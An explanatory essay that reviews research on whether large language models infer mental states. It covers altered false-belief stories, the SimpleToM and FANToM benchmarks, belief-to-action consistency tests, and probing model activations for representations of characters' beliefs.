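To know what Sam believes about a transparent bag, a reader has to work out that she can see through it, that she looks at it while reading the label, and that she recognises what is inside. A model could go wrong at any of these steps. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, accept that altered items can make such extra demands.

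Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested the steps separately by adding one piece of information to a story at a time and checking whether the model's answers improved. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The researchers used 14 stories and asked about each version 20 times.

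| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |

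Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score from 20% to 90%.

Pi and colleagues then tested two other explanations for the improvement. The extra sentence might have helped by putting more words between the label and the question, so they changed it to say that Anna recognised what the label said. GPT-4 scored 27%. The sentence might also have helped by drawing attention to Anna's mind, so they wrote that she "visualizes" what is inside, and GPT-4 scored 56%. Both scores are above 20%, so distance and attention probably explain some of the improvement, but neither explains most of it.

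*Understanding Large Language Models* takes this study as evidence that many of the errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a language model has never seen a transparent bag. The results don't fit that explanation very well. If the errors came from a lack of information about transparent objects, telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside should have helped. GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at ice cream in a clear container knows it is ice cream.

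The step from seeing to knowing is part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge, and it is the first step in the reasoning that the Sally-Anne test is meant to test. So the study doesn't rule out a failure of theory of mind, but it is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 was only matching stories to ones it had seen. The version that says Anna recognises the contents is no closer to Kosinski's originals than the version GPT-4 failed, yet GPT-4 usually answered it correctly. To do so, it still had to work out what Anna loves eating from what she knew and her delight.

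Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than human theory of mind. I'd say only that GPT-4 could often use a character's knowledge once the story had stated it, but often failed to work out that knowledge from what the character saw.

### Too cautious, or right by luck

Strachan and colleagues found a failure on the faux pas test that had a quite different cause. In their version of the curtains story, the question is whether the guest, Lisa, knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 often replied that the story didn't include this information, which is true but counts as wrong. Only two of the GPT models' 349 responses stated that the speaker did know.

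When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to make unsupported claims.

LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It beat people on the original test, with a perfect score in all but one run. But the test asks whether the speaker knew, and the right answer is always no, so a model can pass by always answering that she didn't. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, which suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that she did, or gave no hint either way. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to suit the version. LLaMA2-70B answered much the same way whether the story implied that she knew or gave no hint, and said in every case that someone had made an offensive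 remark.

These alterations tested the process better than Ullman's because they included a comparison between versions. If Strachan and colleagues had only reworded the question, GPT-4's perfect score could have come from the same bias as LLaMA2-70B's. GPT-4's answers to the three versions showed that it was using what the story implied about the speaker's knowledge.

### Giving the altered stories to people

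Ullman assumed his changes would be trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this by giving altered false-belief stories to 757 people and to the GPT models. The models did badly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed on half of the alterations.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because if adults who can infer beliefs fail an altered story, a model's failure on it doesn't show that the model can't infer them. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people and models might both have followed the familiar script or overlooked a physical detail such as transparency. If people pass an altered story and a model fails it, that is still evidence against the model, so researchers need to compare people and models on each story.

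The wording of some of Ullman's stories may also be to blame. The version where Mark phones John about the cat still ends by saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. A reader could reasonably take this to mean that he doesn't know the cat has moved. The story where Sam can't read has a different problem. She has no way of knowing what is in the bag, so neither "chocolate" nor "popcorn" is right.

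Awkward wording doesn't explain all the failures. GPT-3.5 still gave the wrong location for the cat when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, and even when the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

### Reasoning models and new stories

Ullman saw that developers could train on his alterations once he published them, so he declined to provide a systematic way of generating more. He apologised in a footnote for "likely shooting future researchers in the foot".

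*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* therefore uses a new story for each kind of alteration it tests. It tests Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. It also tests Claude with its reasoning turned off. These models are from the 2025 generation, so their scores aren't a guide to the newest systems.

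All the models passed the ordinary Sally-Anne test. On the altered stories, a model earned full marks for a question if both its answer and its reasoning were right, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself. The table shows each model's average score on the two questions about each story.

| Alteration | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
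| Transparent container with a wrong label | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Character can't read the label | 100% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| A friend says what is inside | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Character wrote the wrong label | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Object moves between transparent containers | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Object is on the containers, not in them | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
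| Character hears about the move | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models did far better than GPT-3.5 on most of the alterations, but they had trouble with the same two that GPT-4 had failed completely. In one of the new stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers marked that wrong because the flower on the suitcase was in plain sight.

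They think these two alterations are hard because the reader has to picture the scene, which a language model may be unable to do. But the story about a transparent container with a wrong label seems to take just as much picturing, and Claude, GPT-5 and R1 got full marks on it. Training on published alterations doesn't explain the difference either, since Ullman published all of these alterations in the same paper.

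A better explanation may be that the two failed stories look almost exactly like the Sally-Anne test. Claude's remark about a classic task suggests it recognised the type of story and gave the usual answer. The researchers don't think such recognition explains the models' success in general, because the models also improved on other kinds of test. That is reasonable, but a model could infer beliefs in less familiar stories and still give the usual answer when it recognises a famous story. The summary is also weak evidence, because the reasoning a model writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

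These results are tentative because each row of the table depends on the wording of one story, and the researchers didn't give the stories to people. Someone could also defend Claude's answer about the flower, since Adu might head for the chest before noticing that the flower was somewhere else.

### A new ability or steadier use of an old one

Claude averaged 71% across the whole table with reasoning and 50% without. The researchers don't think reasoning gave it a new ability, citing a finding from other work that training models to reason mostly makes them more reliable at problems the underlying model could already solve some of the time. On this view, earlier models largely had the skills to solve altered stories, but odd wording easily led them to wrong answers.

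In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys, writes a label for it and then reads the label, which says "nike shoes". Claude, run without reasoning, answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake had put the toys in the box himself.

Claude evidently could give the right explanation, but the question may have helped it more than the researchers acknowledge. Claude began its second answer with "You're right to question this!", as if "Why?" meant that the first answer was wrong. This is a milder form of the problem with Clever Hans, whose questioners didn't know they were helping him. The researchers gave half marks for such corrections, so some marks in the table may come from wrong answers that were corrected only after someone asked about them.

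Comparing Claude with and without reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. As the researchers point out, the version without reasoning isn't the underlying model from before the training, so the comparison can't show exactly what the training added. Their explanation is plausible, but one would also expect steadier answers if the training had taught Claude to check for exceptions such as transparent containers and phone calls.

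### More reasoning can produce more of the same mistake

The same study reprints another team's results from a reworded version of ToMi, scored separately for stories in which the character is mistaken and stories in which she is right. All the models except GPT-4o are OpenAI reasoning models, which can do more or less reasoning before they answer.

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
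|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

As o3-mini reasoned more, its score on false-belief stories rose to almost perfect, but its score on true-belief stories fell by about as much, so its average hardly changed. It seems to have become more inclined to assume that the character was wrong, which would look like better tracking of beliefs if only false-belief stories were tested. The larger model o1 improved on true-belief stories when it reasoned more, so more reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

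Researchers can guard against such a bias by pairing each false-belief story with a true-belief version and giving credit only when the model gets both right. If the ToMi stories were paired this way, o3-mini at high effort could score at most 28.5%, because it would fail every pair whose true-belief story it got wrong. A model that always assumed the character was mistaken would score 0%. Kosinski's stricter scoring works this way, and Shapira and colleagues recommend something similar.

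### What follows from a pass or a failure

Even a clear failure on an altered story doesn't prove that a model passed the original without inferring beliefs. A model may infer beliefs from some kinds of evidence and not others, or may infer them except when a story looks familiar enough to trigger a stock answer. The failures do show that success on the original stories poorly predicted how a model would handle other stories about beliefs. Reliance on surface cues is the simplest explanation for GPT-3.5, which failed all eight of Ullman's alterations, but it is less convincing for the reasoning models, which handled most of the alterations.

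Passing an altered story rules out only the shortcuts that would have produced a wrong answer on it. A pass is therefore better evidence that a model infers mental states when nobody has published the change, and when the model also passes stories altered in many other ways.

Ullman thought that even a model that passed all his variations might not have a theory of mind, because people judge a mind partly by what they know about how it works. For example, we don't feel rude when we ignore a recording that tells us to have a nice day, though we would if a person said it. He is right that information about how a system works can outweigh its good behaviour, but the information has to be about that particular system. We know how the recording works, but Ullman described language models as "opaque containers".

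## The argument from answers and actions that do not fit together

Anyone who has worked out that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket can use that in several ways. She can say where Sally will look, expect her to be surprised, or tell her that the marble has moved. If a system correctly names Sally's belief but then treats her as if she had watched the move, it is natural to doubt that it ever worked out what she believes. The argument has three steps:

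1. A system that has inferred someone's belief can use it for many purposes, such as predicting what she will do, judging what she did, and deciding how to treat her.
2. Language models often name a character's belief correctly but then predict, judge or act as though she didn't hold it.
3. Therefore, they probably named the belief without inferring it.

In these tests, researchers keep the story the same and change the task the system must perform, unlike in tests where they alter the story to change what a character could know.

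### What a question gives away

Gurney and colleagues distinguish prompted theory of mind, which a cue in the situation triggers, from spontaneous theory of mind, which happens unintentionally and perhaps uncontrollably. Suppose you are in a queue and notice that the woman in front of you is buying expensive treats. You find yourself thinking, unprompted, that she must have something to celebrate. If a friend then whispers that such things are a waste of money, that prompt may change your view of her.

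The Sally-Anne test prompts the child to focus on Sally's point of view, out of everything in the skit, by asking "Where will Sally look for her marble?" A direct question about a belief gives away even more, because it shows that a mental state is at issue, whose it is, and what it is about. The child only has to supply the content. Outside a test, she also has to work out the rest without a prompt.

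Gurney and colleagues think that most AI systems built to have theory of mind need cues that someone has identified in advance. They compare this with memory research in which people recall more words from a list when they hear a related word. The psychologist Endel Tulving argued that some forgotten memories are intact and lack only a cue. If the comparison holds, a model that succeeds only when prompted might have the ability but be unable to retrieve it by itself.

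### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, compared explicit theory of mind, which means saying what someone knows or believes, with applied theory of mind, which means using an inferred mental state to predict, judge or act when no question asks for that state. In one of their stories, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

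- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
- Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to remember that nobody can see through a Pringles can. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones, and things that happen behind the scenes in restaurants and hotels. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid.

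They have since added newer models, including GPT-5. Guessing would score 50% on each kind of question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

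A model that guessed at random would score about 50% on judging Mary. Llama-3.1-405B scored 10%, so it consistently called people like Mary unreasonable, as if they knew what the reader knows. Young children make a similar mistake when they say Sally will look in the box. A system that assessed doctors or drivers this way would blame them for things they could not have known. According to Gu and colleagues, people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than models do.

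GPT-4o's written reasoning on another story shows how the mistake can happen. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. The question was whether the neighbour would offer to help or would keep away and call animal control. GPT-4o chose animal control. It reasoned that a neighbour who knew or suspected there was a snake in the box would put safety first, but it didn't consider whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

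These scores call for caution because the main character is unaware of the key fact in every story, so the correct answer is always no to the awareness question and yes to the judgment question. A model that tends to answer no will do well on awareness without inferring anything. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, and it seems unlikely that the smaller model understands Mary better. The fixed answers probably also explain why Soubki and Rambow's small models made no mistakes on two of the three kinds of question after training on part of SimpleToM.

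"Reasonable" is also ambiguous. Buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea in one sense, whatever Mary knew, and a model trained to warn people about hazards might take the question that way. This can't be the whole explanation, because the behaviour question contains no such word and most models did much worse on it than on the awareness question.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tested three smaller models on the same stories and also found a gap. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgment. Its overall score of 51.5% is the average of one near-perfect score and two very poor ones, although it resembles the result of guessing.

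The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers collect the answers, though. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgment in Gu and colleagues' study but 74.0% in the later one, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54.6% to 26.2%. The later study took whichever option a model rated as more probable instead of having it write an answer, which may account for the discrepancy. Both models did worse on behaviour than on awareness in both studies, but neither study gives a reliable estimate of the difference.

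### Asking for the same knowledge in several ways

SimpleToM's three questions require different uses of one piece of knowledge, while *FANToM* (2023), a benchmark of invented conversations, tests the same knowledge in different forms. In a typical conversation, one person leaves, the others discuss something, and the person comes back. The model may have to say what the person who left believes about the information she missed, list everyone who could answer a question about it, or say whether a particular person has heard it. Someone who has kept track of who was present can answer all of these questions.

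FANToM's strictest score counts a scenario as passed only if the model gets every question about people's knowledge and beliefs right. People passed 87.5% of scenarios and did about equally well on each form of question. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, passed 12.3%.

The 2026 models do far better. In a re-run on 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets, GPT-5.5 passed 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed more than 60%. They were better at choosing between two stated beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 treated a man who had joined late as if he had heard a story told before he arrived.

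Ordinary slips also lower a strict score. If a scenario has five questions and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others, it will pass 0.92^5, or about 66%, of scenarios. That is close to GPT-5.5's score, so a model could get that score through occasional slips even if it had a stable picture of the conversation. The difference in performance between forms of question is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because random slips would affect all the forms alike. But a list also gives a model more chances to go wrong than a choice between two options does.

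Some of the expected answers are doubtful too. In one conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina comes in, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. A model answered that he thinks she does, because he has mistaken her for Elena, and there is a good case for that answer.

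### Running a prediction backwards

A theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions should work in both directions. If it predicts that someone who believes the thing she wants is in the basket will walk to the basket, it should also imply that someone who walks to the basket probably believes the thing she wants is there. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested whether GPT-4o has such a theory, even one that differs from ours. They checked whether it is coherent, meaning that it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically, whether it is abstract enough to apply across different situations, and whether it is consistent, so that its explanations match its predictions.

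The test of coherence used a story about a man called Jason, who is standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open. The story had 243 versions, covering every combination of nine pairs of beliefs, three preferences and nine pairs of actual contents.

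The actual contents shouldn't affect Jason's choice, so only the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes matter. The walk to the basket is worth it only if he thinks the box holds only fruit he dislikes and the basket holds some he likes. That is true in 4 of the 27 combinations. A rule that always answers "the box" would match a sensible prediction 85% of the time without using any information about Jason.

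GPT-4o's responses matched a model of human reasoning that used beliefs, desires and costs more closely than they matched the rule "always the box" or models that left out one or more of the three. Muchovej and colleagues accept that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind, at least for boxes and baskets.

They then set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each lasts two hours, and the character has beliefs about whether they are action films, romances or both. Every version of the fruit problem has a counterpart in the film problem. If GPT-4o used one theory for both, its answers in one setting should predict its answers in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

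| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 |
| What he believes | 0.78 |
| What he likes | 0.18 |
| What he believes and likes, together | 0.39 |

The two settings may be less equivalent than they look. Someone might gladly walk fifty steps for an apple but refuse to wait an extra 85 minutes for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues think the change from effort to time probably explains why GPT-4o's predictions fitted the human model less well at the festival. It is less obvious why that change should weaken the match so much more for likes than for beliefs.

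The test of consistency avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o with itself within one setting. Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to turn its predictions into the explanations that it ought to give:

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief)

For example, suppose that Jason likes only apples and walks to the basket. This makes sense under only two of the nine pairs of beliefs, those in which he thinks the box holds only oranges and the basket holds either only apples or both fruits. If all nine pairs were equally likely beforehand, a system that predicts his behaviour sensibly should now give each of those two a probability of about 50% and the other seven almost none.

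A system might have a usable theory without following Bayes' rule, so they also tried a more lenient test. They took the belief or desire that GPT-4o had inferred from an action, put it back into the prediction problem, and checked whether GPT-4o then predicted that action. GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both tests and in both settings. Failing the lenient test is quite damaging because it means GPT-4o explained Jason's action with a belief or desire that, by its own predictions, would have led him to do something else.

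Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and explanations are unrelated. Imperfect agreement between the two isn't enough to show that, and they didn't give the problems to people, whose predictions and explanations might not agree perfectly either. They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other models to do similarly, but newer models have improved on FANToM, which is a reason to check.

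### Predicting a partner and playing against one

In all these tests, a model answers questions about people it does not interact with. Some critics say this measures only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and not functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to someone while interacting with them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap" and concludes that a model's predictions about others are a poor guide to its own actions.

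An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose two players each play a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always plays rock. A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. After a few rounds, both players correctly predict rock every time. One plays paper and wins 1 point a round. The other plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and averages

(1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) = 0 points.

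Both players would get full marks on a test of prediction alone, even though one would finish the game about a hundred points ahead of the other. A slightly harder partner copies your last move. To beat that partner, you have to play paper after rock, scissors after paper, and rock after scissors, so you have to use your prediction again in every round.

Many openly available models predicted their partners well but adapted to them poorly, even when the partner followed a very simple policy. The critics take this to show that theory-of-mind benchmarks rely on an assumption that holds only for people, namely that someone reasons the same way when answering a question as when making a move, so her answers are evidence about her moves. Mancoridis and colleagues made a similar point about exams.

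If a model predicts that its partner will play rock and still loses, that is good evidence of a gap between prediction and action, but it has little to do with mental states. A player can beat a partner who always plays rock by noticing the pattern, without considering what the partner believes or wants. The model may or may not have inferred anything about the partner's mind to reach the prediction it failed to use.

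Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, designed a task in which the right action is meant to depend on beliefs. In one example, a character asks another, "Can you open the window?", but the window's handle is broken. If only the listener knows about the handle, he should take this as a request and say that the window won't open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, the speaker may be asking whether the window can still be opened. GPT-4o-mini received the listener's memories and chose one of four actions for him. Lombardi and Lenci ran 200 simulations with various requests, hints and ironic remarks, and report that the model often chose an action that didn't fit the characters' beliefs.

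These failures are hard to interpret. A listener who knows that the handle is broken can say so without thinking about the speaker, so that version hardly tests theory of mind. The version in which both know that it is broken does test it, but many people would probably mention the handle in that case too.

### Arranging what someone believes

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test by asking a model to produce a given belief in someone. The model could move people and objects between rooms but couldn't tell that person anything. In one example, Olivia is in the cafeteria, the laptop is in reception, and the goal is for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia back to the cafeteria, and only then move the laptop. If it moves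 the laptop while Olivia is watching, it fails. Harder goals combine up to three such arrangements or concern what one person thinks another believes.

Slater and colleagues also wrote a question version of every task, with a story in which the goal comes about and questions about what each person believes and where everything is. A model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The table shows how four of the six models did on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. The other two, older models from Anthropic's Haiku line, failed almost all the action tasks.

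| Model | Passed both versions | Passed only the questions | Passed only the action | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |

Claude Opus 4.1 fits the argument well, since it answered the questions correctly in 356 tasks but produced the beliefs in only 160. GPT-5 doesn't fit it, because it passed 338 tasks by answering and 350 by acting, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5 also did better than people, who passed about 55% of the action tasks, although the human participants used a drag-and-drop display and had one attempt at each task.

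GPT-5 passed 74 tasks by acting but failed the question versions, which counts against the view that saying what someone believes is the easier part. Slater and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may do better when it has to act because developers increasingly train models to act as agents. Its answers were also a poor predictor of its actions, which produced the right beliefs in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of the others. If GPT-5 used the same inference for both, the difference might be expected to be bigger. But the question version used a ready-made story, not the events that GPT-5 had brought about, so it could make a mistake on one version and not the other even if it used the same inference.

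Opus 4.1's failures could also be due to bad planning, even if it correctly inferred what Olivia would believe. A model can answer the questions one at a time, but when it acts it has to make every part of the goal true at once, and one wrong move can undo the rest.

GPT-5's success doesn't prove that it inferred beliefs, either. Following the rule "take the person out of the room before you move the object" would achieve many of the simpler goals, and a similar rule about leaving the room solves ordinary Sally-Anne stories. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may have used shortcuts. They found that its scores varied by about 5 percentage points between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, while people's varied by about 1. The setting shouldn't matter to someone keeping track of what Olivia saw. But with only 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a spread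 of 3 or 4 points, so this is weak evidence of shortcuts.

### An ability that goes unused

The main objection to the argument is that people also fail to use what they know about others, and this doesn't make them imposters. You may know that a friend missed last week's meeting and still send her a message that makes sense only to someone who was there. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* cites work on people with certain clinical conditions who can say what others believe but don't use those beliefs to predict what the others will do. Gurney and colleagues point out that children with better self-control do better on the standard tests, so some of those who fail may understand Sally's belief but be unable to stop themselves from pointing to the marble.

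The objection is right that a gap between answers and actions doesn't by itself establish step 3, because a system that has inferred a belief can use it for many purposes but won't always do so. To defend the argument, a critic needs evidence that the inference is missing and not just unused.

Gu and colleagues tested this with a reminder. They first asked the model whether Mary was aware of the mould, then repeated that question and the model's answer before asking about her behaviour or the judgment. The reminder should close the gap if a model can get from the story to what Mary knows, and from what she knows to what she will do, but doesn't join the two steps by itself. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* repeated the test on its smaller models, the last three in the table.

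| Model | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Judgment | Judgment with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best example of an unused ability. When shown its own answer, it predicted almost everyone's behaviour correctly and judged most people fairly. Llama-3.1-405B improved slightly more on behaviour but still called most people unreasonable. Llama could evidently work out what an unaware person would do, but either it couldn't infer that her ignorance excused her or it took "reasonable" in the other sense.

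Weaker hints helped much less. When Gu and colleagues told the models to consider the mental states of everyone involved, GPT-4o's behaviour score fell slightly, to 47.3%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only to 68.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the two scores to 62.8% and 77.2%, but didn't help Llama-3.1-405B. The models needed to be pointed to the particular mental state, as a direct question about a belief does.

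Even a successful reminder doesn't prove that the model had inferred what Mary knew. The model may have answered that she was unaware because it tends to answer no, and then used the reminder as a surface cue to choose what an unaware person would do. Stories in which Mary has found the mould would help to settle this, as true-belief versions do for false-belief stories, but SimpleToM has none.

Solved examples are even harder to interpret. The later study showed each model a similar story with the behaviour question answered. Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour score rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its judgment score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had helped the model use an understanding it already had of what people know, both scores should have risen. The model more probably learnt what sort of answer to give to the behaviour question. The study warns against concluding from an improvement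 that a model already had the knowledge, or from a failure to improve that it never could.

The strongest evidence that something is missing comes from DynToM, a benchmark about how people's mental states change over five scenes. The later study gave three small models a table of the correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions for every scene. Overall scores hardly rose for Llama-3.1-8B (from 19.7% to 22.0%) and GPT-oss-20B (from 13.0% to 14.5%), on questions where guessing would score about 14%. Qwen2.5-7B improved somewhat more, from 35.7% to 42.2%. The models did badly even with the beliefs written out, so failing to use beliefs they had inferred can't be the only reason they failed. They lacked the ability to reason about how one mental state changes into another. Larger models may not have the same trouble.

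A model that reads the story about Mary may work out, without being asked, that she doesn't know about the mould, and then ignore this when it predicts that she will report it. Or it may not consider what she knows until someone asks. Both would produce the same wrong prediction and the same improvement after a reminder, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the model.

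## Looking inside the model for the inference

A researcher with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes while processing the story about Sally, change some of those numbers, and run the story again. This could settle whether the model infers what Sally believes, which test scores can't do, as long as researchers know what they are looking for.

The definition of mental-state inference suggests three things:

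- The model represents what Sally believes separately from where the marble is.
- That representation depends on what Sally saw, heard and did, so it changes if she watched the move through a window.
- The model's answer depends on that representation.

A system that always names the first container has no representation of Sally's belief. A system with the rule about leaving the room might have an internal signal for "Sally was out", and its answer would depend on that signal, but the answer wouldn't change if Sally saw the move through a window or heard about it by phone.

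Some philosophers set a similar requirement for beliefs in general. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes representationalism, the view that having a mental state requires an internal representation with the right functional role. It finds evidence that language models have sophisticated internal representations, but says it is unclear whether they play the right role in producing behaviour. The paper is about whether a model has beliefs of its own, but the requirement makes just as much sense for a model's representation of Sally's belief.

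### Probes and causal interventions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers at any stage are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to predict the next word, such as "basket".

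A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose a model has only two activations at the final token. The probe multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −1, adds the results to get z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z).

| What Sally believes | Activations | z | Probability of "basket" |
|---|---|---|---|
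| The marble is in the basket | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| The marble is in the box | 0.5 and 2.0 | −1.5 | 18% |

Researchers fit the multipliers to some stories and test the probe on others. If the probe does well on the new stories, the activations contain information that correlates with Sally's belief.

It doesn't follow that the model uses this information. A model that has processed the words "Sally did not see" may carry traces of them in its activations even if it answers by naming the first container.

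A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the example, they would keep the story the same but swap the values 2.0 and 0.5. If the model now answers "the box", its answer depended on those numbers. If it still answers "the basket", the probe found information that the model wasn't using. Researchers also need to try random changes of a similar size, because enough damage to any part of a model can change its answers.

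Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models made poor use of information they held. They trained probes on three open models playing games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card in a variant of poker. Acting optimally on the information the probes decoded would have improved the models' results in about 95% of games. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a particular belief about the game, the models' moves changed only slightly.

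They also checked whether the probes, rather than the models, were inferring the hidden facts, by training equally simple predictors on the information stated in the prompt. These predicted the opponent's strategy, which is roughly how often she has made each move, almost as well as the probes did, but they did little better than chance on two harder questions. For those questions, at least, the models must have done some of the inference.

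### Noor and the oat milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looked for beliefs in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two fairly small open models. The researchers used stories from BigToM, including one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement, in this case about the milk, and trained one probe to tell whether the statement was true according to the character and another to tell whether it was actually true.

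| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement about the pitcher | True according to Noor? | Actually true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | It contains oat milk | Yes | No |

In Mistral, many attention heads carried information about what was actually true. Most were no better than chance for Noor's belief, but a probe could read it from a group in the middle layers with over 80% accuracy. The table shows why the probe was reading more than the words "does not see". Neither those words nor the kind of milk alone determines whether the statement fits Noor's belief. A probe that only adds up weighted clues can't get all four rows right from those two clues, so the model must already have combined them to some extent.

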